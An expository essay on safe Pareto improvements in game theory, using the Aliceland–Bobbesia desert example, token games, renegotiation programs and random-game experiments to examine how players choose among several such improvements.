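# Choosing among several safe Pareto improvements

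## What a safe Pareto improvement is

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how people play a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever would have happened without the change. In game theory, a game is a situation in which what each party gets depends on the choices of all of them, such as a border dispute or a price war. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for players who hand a decision over to representatives, and later work, much of it about bargaining between AI systems, has broadened it. SPIs are appealing because bargainers can use them to make a breakdown less harmful without first settling who deserves what. However, a game may have several SPIs, and the players may rank them differently.

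### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is the Demand Game. Aliceland and Bobbesia lie on either side of a desert that neither cared about until geologists found oil in it. Each country can demand the desert or not, and can do either with or without an army. The table gives the payoffs, Aliceland's first. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for that country, but the numbers aren't comparable between countries, so a 2 for Aliceland and a 2 for Bobbesia need not be equally good.

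| Aliceland's move (rows), Bobbesia's move (columns) | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs of 5 arise because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So whatever Bobbesia does, Aliceland does better with an army than without one, and the same is true for Bobbesia. In game theory terms, the armed moves strictly dominate the unarmed ones. Removing the dominated moves leaves only the top left quarter of the table. There, if both countries demand, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. If only one demands, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

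A Pareto improvement on an outcome is another outcome that is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. Each of the other three outcomes in that quarter is a Pareto improvement on war. Those three are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change from them would make one country better off without making the other worse off.

Two sensible countries can still end up at war because they may aim for different Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player gains by switching alone. Leaving aside random play, the reduced game has two. In one, Aliceland demands and Bobbesia yields, and in the other, Bobbesia demands and Aliceland yields. Each country prefers the equilibrium in which it demands. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both demand and they fight. Game theory has no agreed procedure for choosing among equilibria. Oesterheld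 and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call this task of equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Being more capable may not help the players either. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, point out that even arbitrarily capable agents can start from different prior beliefs, or reason differently under limited computing power, and so make incompatible demands.

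In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what the players get if they fail to agree. If two governments are bargaining over who will yield the desert, the disagreement point is war, which gives each of them −3. If they are bargaining over whether to change the rules of the contest, it is whatever the contest would have produced under the old rules, which neither government knows in advance.

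### Taking the war out

In the story, each parliament appoints a commission to choose its country's moves, one led by Alice and the other by Bob, because it trusts the commission's strategic judgement more than its own. The parliaments' instructions are public and binding. Left to itself, each parliament would tell its commission to do whatever is best for the country. The default is the outcome of those instructions, which might be war or one of the peaceful outcomes.

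Under the SPI, both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army, so the commissions can choose only between an unarmed demand and unarmed restraint. The parliaments also tell the commissions to value each outcome as they would the corresponding outcome of the armed game, perhaps by paying them accordingly. A clash of two unarmed demands therefore counts as −3 for each commission, although it is worth 1 to each country because the leaders cannot start a war without soldiers. Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones.

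| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs by default (armed) | Value in the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the SPI (unarmed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the war row changes for the countries. Making the commissions dread a harmless clash looks odd, but it makes this safe. If the parliaments instead banned armies and let the commissions work with the countries' true payoffs, demanding would strictly dominate, because it brings 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 against restraint. Both commissions would always demand, and each country would always get 1. Aliceland might have got 2 by default, so this could leave it worse off. With the altered numbers, the commissions are as cautious as before,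 and a country that would have won the desert still wins it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, describes the general method, which is to make conflict less harmful but commit to bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

### The definition and its two assumptions

Write Γ for the original game, Γˢ for the changed one, Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives reach when they play Γ, and **u** for the payoffs that the original players attach to outcomes. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

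**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every player. The SPI is strict if, in addition, some player has a positive chance of doing better. The payoffs on both sides are the players' own. The numbers in the representatives' instructions affect only how they play.

Nobody can check the inequality by observing play, because the representatives play only one of the two games. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore use two assumptions to relate play in one game to play in the other. The first is that representatives never play strictly dominated moves, and that deleting such moves does not change how they play what remains. The second is that representatives play isomorphic games the same way once all strictly dominated moves are gone. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the labels of the moves and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs.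 Formally, player *i*'s payoffs in one game equal λᵢ times that player's payoffs in the other plus a constant cᵢ, with λᵢ positive.

The proof for the desert starts by deleting the dominated moves from the Demand Game, which leaves its armed quarter. The unarmed game, with the numbers in the new instructions, is isomorphic to that quarter (here λ is 1 and c is 0). So the commissions both demand in the unarmed game exactly when they would have gone to war in the original, and the other three outcomes correspond in the same way. The four rows of the table show that no country ever does worse than it would have in the original game.

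The assumption that dominated moves can be deleted is standard in game theory, but it stops being plausible if the representatives can make binding promises of their own or play the game repeatedly. The assumption about isomorphic games is easier to doubt, because labels sometimes matter to people. A commission might hesitate to send soldiers but willingly send its leader, regardless of the payoffs in its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context belongs in the description of the game, so one must either carry it over along with the moves or drop the assumption for that case. To show that the two assumptions are at least consistent, they imagine representatives who each own a book with one page for every kind of fully reduced game. A representative removes the dominated moves from the game at hand, finds the matching page and plays the move printed there. Such representatives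 satisfy both assumptions, and their employers don't need to know what the book recommends.

### Why the players avoid probabilities

A more obvious way to improve on the default is to estimate its average value and agree on something better, but the parliaments delegated the decision precisely because they could not evaluate the game themselves. In the Demand Game, one could argue that the commissions will play the one equilibrium that treats them alike, since the countries are in identical positions. Each commission then demands with probability 1/4, war occurs with probability 1/16, and each country gets 0.75 on average, so both would do better by agreeing to an outcome worth 1 to each. This argument depends on a symmetry that most games lack. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention the equilibrium in a footnote and set it aside.

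The players face what is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Without probabilities, a player can still judge an SPI to be better than going without it, because the SPI is at least as good under every model of how the representatives think and better under some model.

The test rules out some changes that would benefit both players on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a game in which the representatives might land on (4, 0) half the time and on (0, 4) the other half, an average of 2 each, while the players could have had (3, 3) for certain. No SPI can replace those outcomes with (3, 3), because the player who would have got 4 would be worse off.

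Simply agreeing on a fair split has a similar problem. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will back down, it expects close to 2 from the default and has no reason to accept 1. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives a sharper example, the Seaway Dispute, in which two countries contest a passage opened by melting ice. By default, if one country sends its navy while the other only announces its claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both countries expect nearly 5, no single agreement can satisfy them, because no outcome yields more than 7 in total. Countries may also feign confidence, since this is a good haggling tactic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, announcing a talk by Sauerberg, lists such posturing among the obstacles that SPIs are meant to avoid. Both countries can sign an SPI while keeping their optimistic forecasts,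 whether sincere or feigned. They also don't need a shared idea of fairness, which, as DiGiovanni notes, the classic bargaining formulas require.

### Promises that depend on promises

If Bobbesia gave up its army and Aliceland did not, Aliceland could invade and collect 5, so neither parliament will sign the new instructions unconditionally. They need a conditional commitment, a binding promise whose content depends on what the other players have promised. For the desert, it could be "If the other country's instruction is the same as this one, play the unarmed game by the new numbers; otherwise, demand with an army."

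A country that submits any other instruction then faces an armed demand, against which it can get at most 0. Under the SPI each country gets at least 0, so neither gains by deviating. The pair of instructions is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the parliaments choose instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that for any SPI, some equilibrium of this kind carries it out, provided that the default gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

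Conditional commitments are older than SPIs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better by defecting, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Economists in the 1980s described programs for this game that cooperate if the other player's program is identical and defect otherwise. A contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed works similarly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests two other examples, climate bills that bind a country only if other countries' bills contain certain terms, and smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that execute transactions when set conditions are met. Commitments can also do harm. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify that the other has done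 the same.

### Three ways to carry out an SPI

In the desert story, the parliaments instruct their representatives to act on altered payoffs. Sometimes one player can do this alone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) considers a business owner whose rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless the owner leaves a market. The owner makes an AI agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, the owner is not harmed. In tests on 101 scenarios, simply prompting a language model to behave this way worked much worse than fine-tuning it or having it translate the new threat into an ordinary one and answer the translation in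 a fresh context. Nobody has to estimate how strong the rival's position is, but the rival must believe that the agent really has the new goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this requires seeing clearly how the representative decides, which seems infeasible when the people with a stake in the result make the decisions in their own heads.

Their alternative is a token game, in which the moves are only symbols. The players write their token moves on slips of paper, reveal them, and then do in the real game whatever they committed to do for that combination. In the Seaway Dispute, every default payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so payoffs of 5 and 0 become 5 and 2, and joint control rises from 2 each to 3.2 each. The token game is isomorphic to the original, and the countries should play both the same way. They have to deliver its payoffs through lotteries over real outcomes, so the token outcome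 that stands for a naval war still carries some chance of one. (The paper prints −5.5 each for that outcome, but the formula gives −4, which an even lottery between joint control and war would deliver.) Anyone can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, which lets courts or reputation enforce the deal.

This version of the method applies to fewer games, and the Demand Game is not one of them. Nobody can improve on (2, 0) or (0, 2), so a rescaling would have to leave both 0 and 2 unchanged. Only the rescaling that changes nothing does that, so the payoff from war stays at −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer's own token games avoid the problem because the representatives follow one set of payoffs while the players receive another.

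Renegotiation programs, the method of DiGiovanni and colleagues, leave the original game unchanged. Each player commits to a program that computes the default outcome and, if it is inefficient, tries to replace it with one that is better for all. For example, two parties who would by default fight over a territory might instead accept a lottery that gives each of them the land with the same probability as winning the war. Because the programs compute the default directly, this method does not need the assumption about isomorphic games, but each program must be able to read the other. The programs must also agree on a replacement. In an example from Macé and colleagues, one party will accept only the lottery weighted by the odds of winning and the other only an even coin toss, so both fall back on the default and go to war.

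## Establish how far the parties disagree

The two parties with incompatible lotteries both wanted to avoid a war, but they fought because each insisted on its own lottery. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. When a game has several SPIs and the players rank them differently, they must agree on one before anyone benefits. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether renegotiation might "just reproduce the same coordination problem it was intended to solve" and concede that it partly does.

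How far the players disagree depends on the game. They may share a favourite SPI, in which case they have nothing to settle, or each may gain almost nothing from the SPI that the other likes best. It therefore helps to measure the disagreement before looking for a way to resolve it.

Even listing the options can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has any non-trivial SPI of the kind used in the desert is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They add that the number of SPIs that no other SPI improves on can grow exponentially with the size of the game. In token games, players can quickly compute the SPI that scores best on a given criterion, such as the largest minimum improvement across players and outcomes, but they first have to agree on the criterion.

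### Dividing a gain, or choosing which outcome to improve

The Demand Game has only one non-trivial SPI, the ban on armies. To create a selection problem, Oesterheld and Conitzer give each country one more unarmed move, labelled DL′. It works like an ordinary unarmed demand, except that if both countries choose it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert.

The parliaments can now remove war as an outcome in two ways. They can let the commissions choose between restraint and the ordinary unarmed demand, so that a clash gives each country 1. Or they can let the commissions choose between restraint and DL′, so that a clash gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0. Either way, the commissions still count a clash as −3, so both versions are safe. Aliceland prefers the version with DL′, and Bobbesia prefers the other.

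Each country can tell which SPI it prefers without estimating the probability of war. The two SPIs differ only in what replaces war, and Aliceland prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1 however likely war is. The probability only affects how much a country expects to gain from getting the SPI it prefers.

Forecasts matter more when SPIs improve different outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of the Demand Game in which one SPI mostly improves on war and another mostly improves on the three peaceful outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the first SPI only raises each country's payoff from war by 4, and the second only raises each country's payoff from every peaceful outcome by 0.5. If *p* is the probability of war by default, the first SPI is worth 4*p* on average to each country and the second is worth 0.5(1 − *p*). A country should therefore prefer the first if it thinks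 *p* is above 1/9. If Aliceland puts the chance of war at 1/16 and Bobbesia puts it at 1/4, they will want different SPIs, even though each SPI benefits both countries equally.

The countries could in principle settle that dispute by pooling their evidence about how the commissions would behave, although evidence wouldn't settle who should annex the desert. But pooling evidence may not be an option for players who turned to SPIs because they couldn't estimate such probabilities. These players can tell that both SPIs are better than the default and still not know which one they want. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that some or all of the players may be in this position.

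### What is at stake in the desert

Suppose the countries also have a mirror-image move under which Bobbesia peacefully annexes the desert after a clash. They can then choose among three SPIs. War gives each country −3, so a country that gets 2 instead gains 5 whenever war would have happened, or 5*p* on average. The other gains are calculated the same way.

| What replaces war | Aliceland's average gain | Bobbesia's average gain |
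|---|---|---|
| Aliceland annexes the desert (2, 0) | 5*p* | 3*p* |
| Even outcome (1, 1) | 4*p* | 4*p* |
| Bobbesia annexes the desert (0, 2) | 3*p* | 5*p* |

Each country gains 3*p* from its least favourite of these SPIs and 5*p* from its favourite, so its least favourite still gives it three fifths of the gain from its favourite. That fraction doesn't depend on *p*, so the countries would agree on it even if they disagreed about how likely war is.

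The stakes look modest, then, but the countries can lose the whole gain if they fail to agree. Suppose the even outcome is unavailable, and each parliament must name one of the two lopsided SPIs in its instructions. The instructions must also cover the case where the parliaments name different SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this question in a footnote and leave it open. The simplest rule is to apply the default, in which case neither country gains anything.

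| Parliaments' choices | Aliceland's average gain | Bobbesia's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both name Aliceland's favourite | 5*p* | 3*p* |
| Both name Bobbesia's favourite | 3*p* | 5*p* |
| They name different SPIs | 0 | 0 |

This contest resembles the original one over the desert. It has two equilibria without random play, one for each SPI, and each country prefers the one in which the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, both parliaments choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that Aliceland names its own favourite. Bobbesia gains 3*pq* on average if it names Aliceland's favourite and 5*p*(1 − *q*) if it names its own. Bobbesia is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires *q* = 5/8. By symmetry, Bobbesia also names its own favourite with probability 5/8.

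The parliaments then settle on Aliceland's favourite with probability 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/64, and on Bobbesia's with the same probability. They therefore match with probability 30/64, slightly less than half. Each country's average gain is 15/64 × 5*p* + 15/64 × 3*p* = 1.875*p*, which is less than the 3*p* it would get if both parliaments named the other country's favourite.

If the commissions play the symmetric equilibrium of the armed game, *p* is 1/16. Each country then gets 0.75 on average by default, about 0.87 if the parliaments choose between the lopsided SPIs at random in this way, and 1.00 under the SPI with the even outcome. The random contest therefore gives each country a little under half of the gain it would get from the even SPI.

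The 0.87 is not a prediction. Two parliaments that always named their own favourites would stay at 0.75, and two that found some way to coordinate would do much better. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that players can have their representatives randomize between SPIs in a coordinated way. A fair public coin toss between the two lopsided SPIs would gain each country 4*p* on average, as much as the even outcome, so the loss in the random contest comes entirely from mismatches. The parliaments would still have to agree on the coin toss, though, and one might ask for a biased coin.

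### How wide the choice can be

A menu of two or three SPIs is artificially short. In the token games that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, the players can attach any lottery over real outcomes to each combination of token moves, so the menu becomes a continuous range. Their Theorem 15 describes average payoffs that SPIs can reach in this setting when there are two players, which shows how much the players may have to argue about.

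Each outcome can be plotted as a point on a graph, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. The lotteries over these outcomes fill in a convex shape, and its upper right edge is the efficient frontier. What the theorem guarantees depends on whether some point in the shape is at least as good for both players as every outcome that might occur by default.

If there is such a point, the players can safely reach the entire stretch of frontier above and to the right of all the marked outcomes, because they can commit to any point on it regardless of the token moves. The theorem also uses two straight segments. One joins the frontier point where player 1 gets its worst default payoff to the frontier point where it gets its best, and the other does the same for player 2. An SPI can achieve any pair of average payoffs that improves on the default average,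 provided that some point on the frontier stretch or on either segment is at least as good as that pair for both players.

In the proof for player 1's segment, every marked outcome moves straight up to the segment, which keeps player 1's payoff fixed and raises player 2's. Because the segment is straight, the average of the outcomes also moves straight up to it, so the players can carry out the change without knowing the probabilities that produced the average.

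The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much SPIs can differ in who gains. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. By default, both defect. With lotteries, the players can safely move to any point on the frontier from (2, 3.5) through (3, 3) to (3.5, 2). Both ends of this range are SPIs, even though player 2 gains 1.5 and player 1 gains nothing at one end, and the reverse is true at the other.

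If no point beats every possible default outcome for both players, the theorem guarantees much less, covering only improvements that lie below both segments. Sometimes there are none, as in the game from the previous section whose default is (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half. In that game, the two segments coincide, and the default average of (2, 2) already lies on them. Both default outcomes are efficient, so there is no improvement for the players to disagree about.

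The desert falls between these extremes. Of the four outcomes in the armed quarter, only war is inefficient. If the countries leave invasions out of their lotteries, all they can do is choose which mixture of peaceful outcomes replaces war. With *p* = 1/16, the efficient averages they can reach run from about (0.94, 1.06) to (1.06, 0.94). If they were instead bargaining over ordinary improvements on the average default payoff, they could consider everything efficient from (0.75, 1.25) to (1.25, 0.75), a range four times as wide. (Oesterheld and Conitzer write that every Pareto improvement in this part of the Demand Game is equivalent to some SPI. These numbers contradict that, since giving Bobbesia 1.25 on average would mean changing peaceful outcomes that are already efficient.)

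The safety requirement therefore narrows the dispute to what happens in place of war. The table compares the three games. The gains are averages, and a player's favourite is the SPI that gives it the most.

| Game | Gain at own favourite SPI | Gain at the other player's favourite | Gain at the even compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with lotteries | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Desert, war with probability *p* | 5*p* | 3*p* | 4*p* |
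| Default always (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How often players disagree in random games

These examples were all built by hand. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) looked for the same patterns in 350,000 random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine moves per player, and drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They then computed which SPIs each game allows under eight frameworks, each a set of promises the players can make.

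The most basic framework is a commitment to one fixed lottery over outcomes, whatever the players would have done by default. The others start from altered payoffs (the method used in the desert) or token games. Some frameworks also let the players make transfers, which are promises to pay each other depending on the outcome. One framework lets them promise to burn some of their own payoff, and another lets them give their representatives duplicate copies of a move.

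For each game and framework, Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated the choice among SPIs as a bargaining problem whose disagreement point is playing the original game. They sorted the results into four regimes:

- The game has no SPI.
- Only one player can gain from an SPI.
- Both players can gain, and they have the same favourite.
- Both players can gain, and their favourites differ. This is the only regime that Sauerberg and Oesterheld count as genuine bargaining.

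Two ratios were measured in the genuine bargaining problems. The concession ratio is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that a player still gets at the other player's favourite SPI. The Nash compromise ratio is the fraction of that gain the player gets under the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the largest product of the two players' gains. For comparison, the desert has a concession ratio of 0.6 and a Nash compromise ratio of 0.8, and the Prisoner's Dilemma with lotteries has 0 and about 0.67.

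| Framework | No SPI (% of games) | Only one player can gain (%) | Favourites coincide (%) | Genuine bargaining (%) | Concession ratio | Nash compromise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered payoffs | 93.59 | 0 | 6.19 | 0.22 | 0.462 | 0.818 |
| Altered payoffs, duplicate moves | 92.56 | 0 | 6.76 | 0.68 | 0.754 | 0.922 |
| Altered payoffs, transfers | 87.90 | 0 | 4.67 | 7.43 | 0.067 | 0.539 |
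| Token games | 90.97 | 0.99 | 4.88 | 3.17 | 0.149 | 0.683 |
| Token games, burning | 89.36 | 2.60 | 4.87 | 3.17 | 0.141 | 0.680 |
| Token games, transfers | 53.68 | 33.03 | 4.94 | 8.35 | 0.086 | 0.617 |
| Fixed lottery | 92.49 | 0 | 4.85 | 2.66 | 0.139 | 0.666 |
| Fixed lottery, transfers | 89.88 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.37 | 0.099 | 0.552 |

In games where both players can gain from altered payoffs, they want different SPIs only about 3% of the time, compared with 39% for plain token games and 63% for token games with transfers. Disputes over altered payoffs are also milder, since a player who accepts the other's favourite SPI keeps 46% of its best possible gain on average, compared with 15% in token games.

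A likely reason is that altered payoffs in this experiment don't include lotteries, so the players can only move the default outcomes onto other cells of the original payoff table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only cell that is better than mutual defection for both players, so they have no reason to disagree about which improvement to choose. With lotteries, each player can push for outcomes on the frontier that favor them more, up to the point where the other gains nothing.

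The concession ratio for altered payoffs is based on only 759 games, because genuine bargaining was so rare under that framework, while the ratio for token games is based on 11,084. More importantly, each ratio is an average over a different set of games, those in which that framework produced genuine bargaining, so some of the difference between frameworks may come from the games rather than the promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's choice of Nash's bargaining solution hardly affects the ratios. They also tried three other standard solutions, and in every framework the players' average ratios under the four solutions differed by 0.063 or less on average.

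### More improvements, harder choices

Transfers make SPIs much more common. In token games, they raise the proportion of games with an SPI from 9% to 46% and the proportion with genuine bargaining from 3.17% to 8.35%, but both ratios fall. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that players who can pay each other can also redistribute the gains, with every unit one player receives coming from the other.

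Most of the extra SPIs cause no such dispute, because only one player can gain from them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on an asymmetric version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and both do badly if both dare. The payoffs are (−9, −9) if both dare, (6, 1) if only player 1 dares, (1, 5) if only player 2 dares and (3, 3) if both swerve. With transfers, an SPI can turn each of player 1's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2, which raises −9 to −6, 1 to 2 and 3 to 3.6, and leaves 6 unchanged. Player 2's payoffs stay the same, so player 2 is indifferent to signing. No other SPI of this kind gives either player more in any outcome, so neither has reason to hold out for a different one.

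Transfers lower the ratios but increase what the players can gain in total. Every token SPI that is available without transfers remains available with them, and the average total gain from the best SPI rises from 0.046 to 0.151. A player's compromise may be a smaller fraction of its best possible gain simply because its best possible gain has grown. Transfers do harm only if the additional options prevent an agreement that the players would otherwise have reached. The experiment doesn't test this, since it measures what players would get from various agreements, not how often they reach one.

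Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose a method that takes the trade-off to its limit, though they don't include it in the experiment. The players sell an outsider a security that pays out when the token game ends badly. Take a symmetric version of Chicken, with payoffs of (5, 1) and (1, 5) if one player dares, (3, 3) if both swerve and (−9, −9) if both dare. The players commit to always carrying out a real outcome with a total payoff of 6, and then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff from the token outcome. If both dare in the token game, their payoffs total −18, which leaves a surplus of 24 for the holder of the security. In the symmetric equilibrium each player dares with probability 1/6, so both dare with probability 1/36. A buyer who expects that equilibrium would therefore pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, which the players keep whatever happens.

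Under mild assumptions about the buyer, this works in almost any game whose outcomes differ in total payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players share the price equally, but the argument for safety would work for any other split, because adding a fixed amount to all of one player's payoffs doesn't change how it should play. The selection problem is then only about how to divide money. One player's favourite split leaves the other with nothing, and an equal split gives each player half of what it would get under its favourite.

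### When forecasts create the dispute

These percentages are a poor guide to real disputes because the experiment draws each player's payoffs independently of the other's. Two countries that want the same desert, or two firms that want the same market, have opposed interests. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld used normally distributed payoffs instead, they found the same pattern in how common and how large SPIs are. They report no such check for the bargaining figures, which they present as a rough picture.

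The assumption that all remaining outcomes are equally likely matters at least as much. In the desert example, it would put the chance of war at 1/4, compared with 1/16 in the symmetric equilibrium. It also gives both players the same forecast, so the experiment cannot detect disputes that arise because the players expect different outcomes.

Another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples shows how much this can hide. They start from the symmetric version of Chicken and give player 2 a third move, Concede, which would produce payoffs of (8, 0). Swerving strictly dominates conceding, so player 2 would never concede by default. But with transfers, the players can commit to that outcome and share its total of 8. The table compares Sauerberg and Oesterheld's SPI, which turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, with another possible SPI, which adds 2 to each of player 1's payoffs.

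| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Payoffs under 0.5*v* + 2.5 | Payoffs with 2 added for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −7, −9 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 1 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, the first SPI gives each player an average gain of 2.5, and no other SPI of this kind gives either player more. In the experiment, this game would count as a case of coinciding favourites.

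Suppose player 1 is certain that it will dare and player 2 will swerve. It expects 5 by default and 5 under the first SPI, so it expects to gain nothing from an agreement that looked ideal. It would much rather have the 2 added to its own payoffs. If player 2 is just as certain of the opposite outcome, it wants the 2 for itself. Each player now expects to gain nothing from the other's favourite SPI, so the concession ratio has dropped from 1 to 0 even though the payoffs haven't changed.

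Sauerberg and Oesterheld's calculations also assume that both players know what every SPI is worth to each of them. They acknowledge that these values depend on private beliefs, which players may misrepresent. In this example, a player who expects all four outcomes to be equally likely could pretend to be certain of winning and demand the extra 2 in return for signing. SPIs are meant to make such posturing pointless, but having several to choose from gives players a reason to posture again.

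## Let the other side choose

A player can avoid haggling over SPIs by deciding in advance to let the other player choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a "dove-ish" instruction to accept whatever SPI the other player demands, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. They admit that the selection problem is real, but argue that a player can benefit from SPIs this way without solving it.

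The condition matters because even a change that helps no one counts as an SPI. If Bobbesia promised to accept any SPI, a careless or hostile Aliceland could name one that leaves war in place. The condition requires Aliceland to name an SPI that leaves no safe gain unused, and in the Demand Game every such SPI removes war. Let *p* be the default probability of war. Even the SPI Aliceland likes best gains Bobbesia 3*p* on average, so Bobbesia can tell without estimating *p* that letting Aliceland choose is better than going without an SPI.

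In other games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with lotteries, a compliant player may gain nothing. The same could happen in the desert if the countries allowed lotteries that include invasions. Aliceland could propose replacing war with a 60% chance of invading an unarmed Bobbesia and a 40% chance of annexing the desert peacefully. That lottery is worth 3.8 to Aliceland and −3 to Bobbesia. Nobody can improve on it safely, so it meets the condition even though it is no better than war for Bobbesia. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's concession ratio measures what a compliant player keeps when the other picks its favourite. In their random games, a player would therefore lose more by yielding in token games than with altered payoffs.

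### When two instructions meet

Yielding works best when the other player makes a demand. The table shows the possible pairings in the desert, using the gains from the previous section.

| Aliceland's instruction | Bobbesia's instruction | Result | Aliceland's average gain | Bobbesia's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand own favourite | Comply | Aliceland's favourite | 5*p* | 3*p* |
| Comply | Demand own favourite | Bobbesia's favourite | 3*p* | 5*p* |
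| Demand own favourite | Demand own favourite | Default | 0 | 0 |
| Comply | Comply | No proposal to follow | Depends on the fallback | Depends on the fallback |

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a compliant instruction needs a clause for the case where everyone complies. They consider this a lesser problem, and it is in the sense that neither player is holding out for anything, but the clause can be worth a lot. Without it, two compliant parliaments get the default, and the choice between demanding and complying is the same contest as in the previous section, where parliaments that randomized gained 1.875*p* each.

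Suppose instead that both instructions call for a fair coin toss between the two favourites if both parliaments comply. The toss gives each country 4*p* on average. If a parliament thinks the other will comply with probability *c*, it expects to gain 5*pc* by demanding and 4*pc* + 3*p*(1 − *c*) by complying. These are equal when *c* is 3/4, and each country then gains 3.75*p* on average, twice as much as without the coin toss.

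The fallback has to be compatible with the other player's. DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting for them. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth the reverse, a third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0. An assistant could run a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always asks for the other person's favourite. If both assistants ran such programs, each would ask for its owner's favourite and they would fail to schedule a meeting.

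A yielding program can also be exploited. If one person expects the other to submit one, the best reply is a program that never yields. If both people reason this way, they both submit programs that never yield and again don't meet.

Two demanding players do less damage when choosing between SPIs, because falling back on the default does not make war more likely.

### Accepting just often enough

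Since the parliaments' instructions are public, Aliceland has no reason to offer a compliant Bobbesia anything better than the SPI that suits Aliceland best. Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) illustrates this with four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who always cooperate get 12 each, and two who always defect get 8 each. Suppose one player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the other cooperates in all four. The proposer would get 14, and the other player would get 9, which is still more than 8. Yudkowsky thinks a rational player should refuse, because anyone who can read the code of a player that accepts such deals will offer it nothing else.

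But if both players refuse any proposal that gives them less than they consider fair, even a slight difference of opinion leaves them with the default. A player can avoid this by accepting a greedy proposal only some of the time. Suppose Bobbesia considers the even SPI fair, with gains of (4*p*, 4*p*), and Aliceland proposes its own favourite, with gains of (5*p*, 3*p*). If Bobbesia accepts with probability *a* and otherwise lets the default stand, Aliceland gains 5*pa* on average, which is less than 4*p* whenever *a* is below 4/5. If Bobbesia accepts 79% of the time, Bobbesia gains 2.37*p* on average and Aliceland gains 3.95*p*, slightly less than it would have gained by proposing the even SPI.

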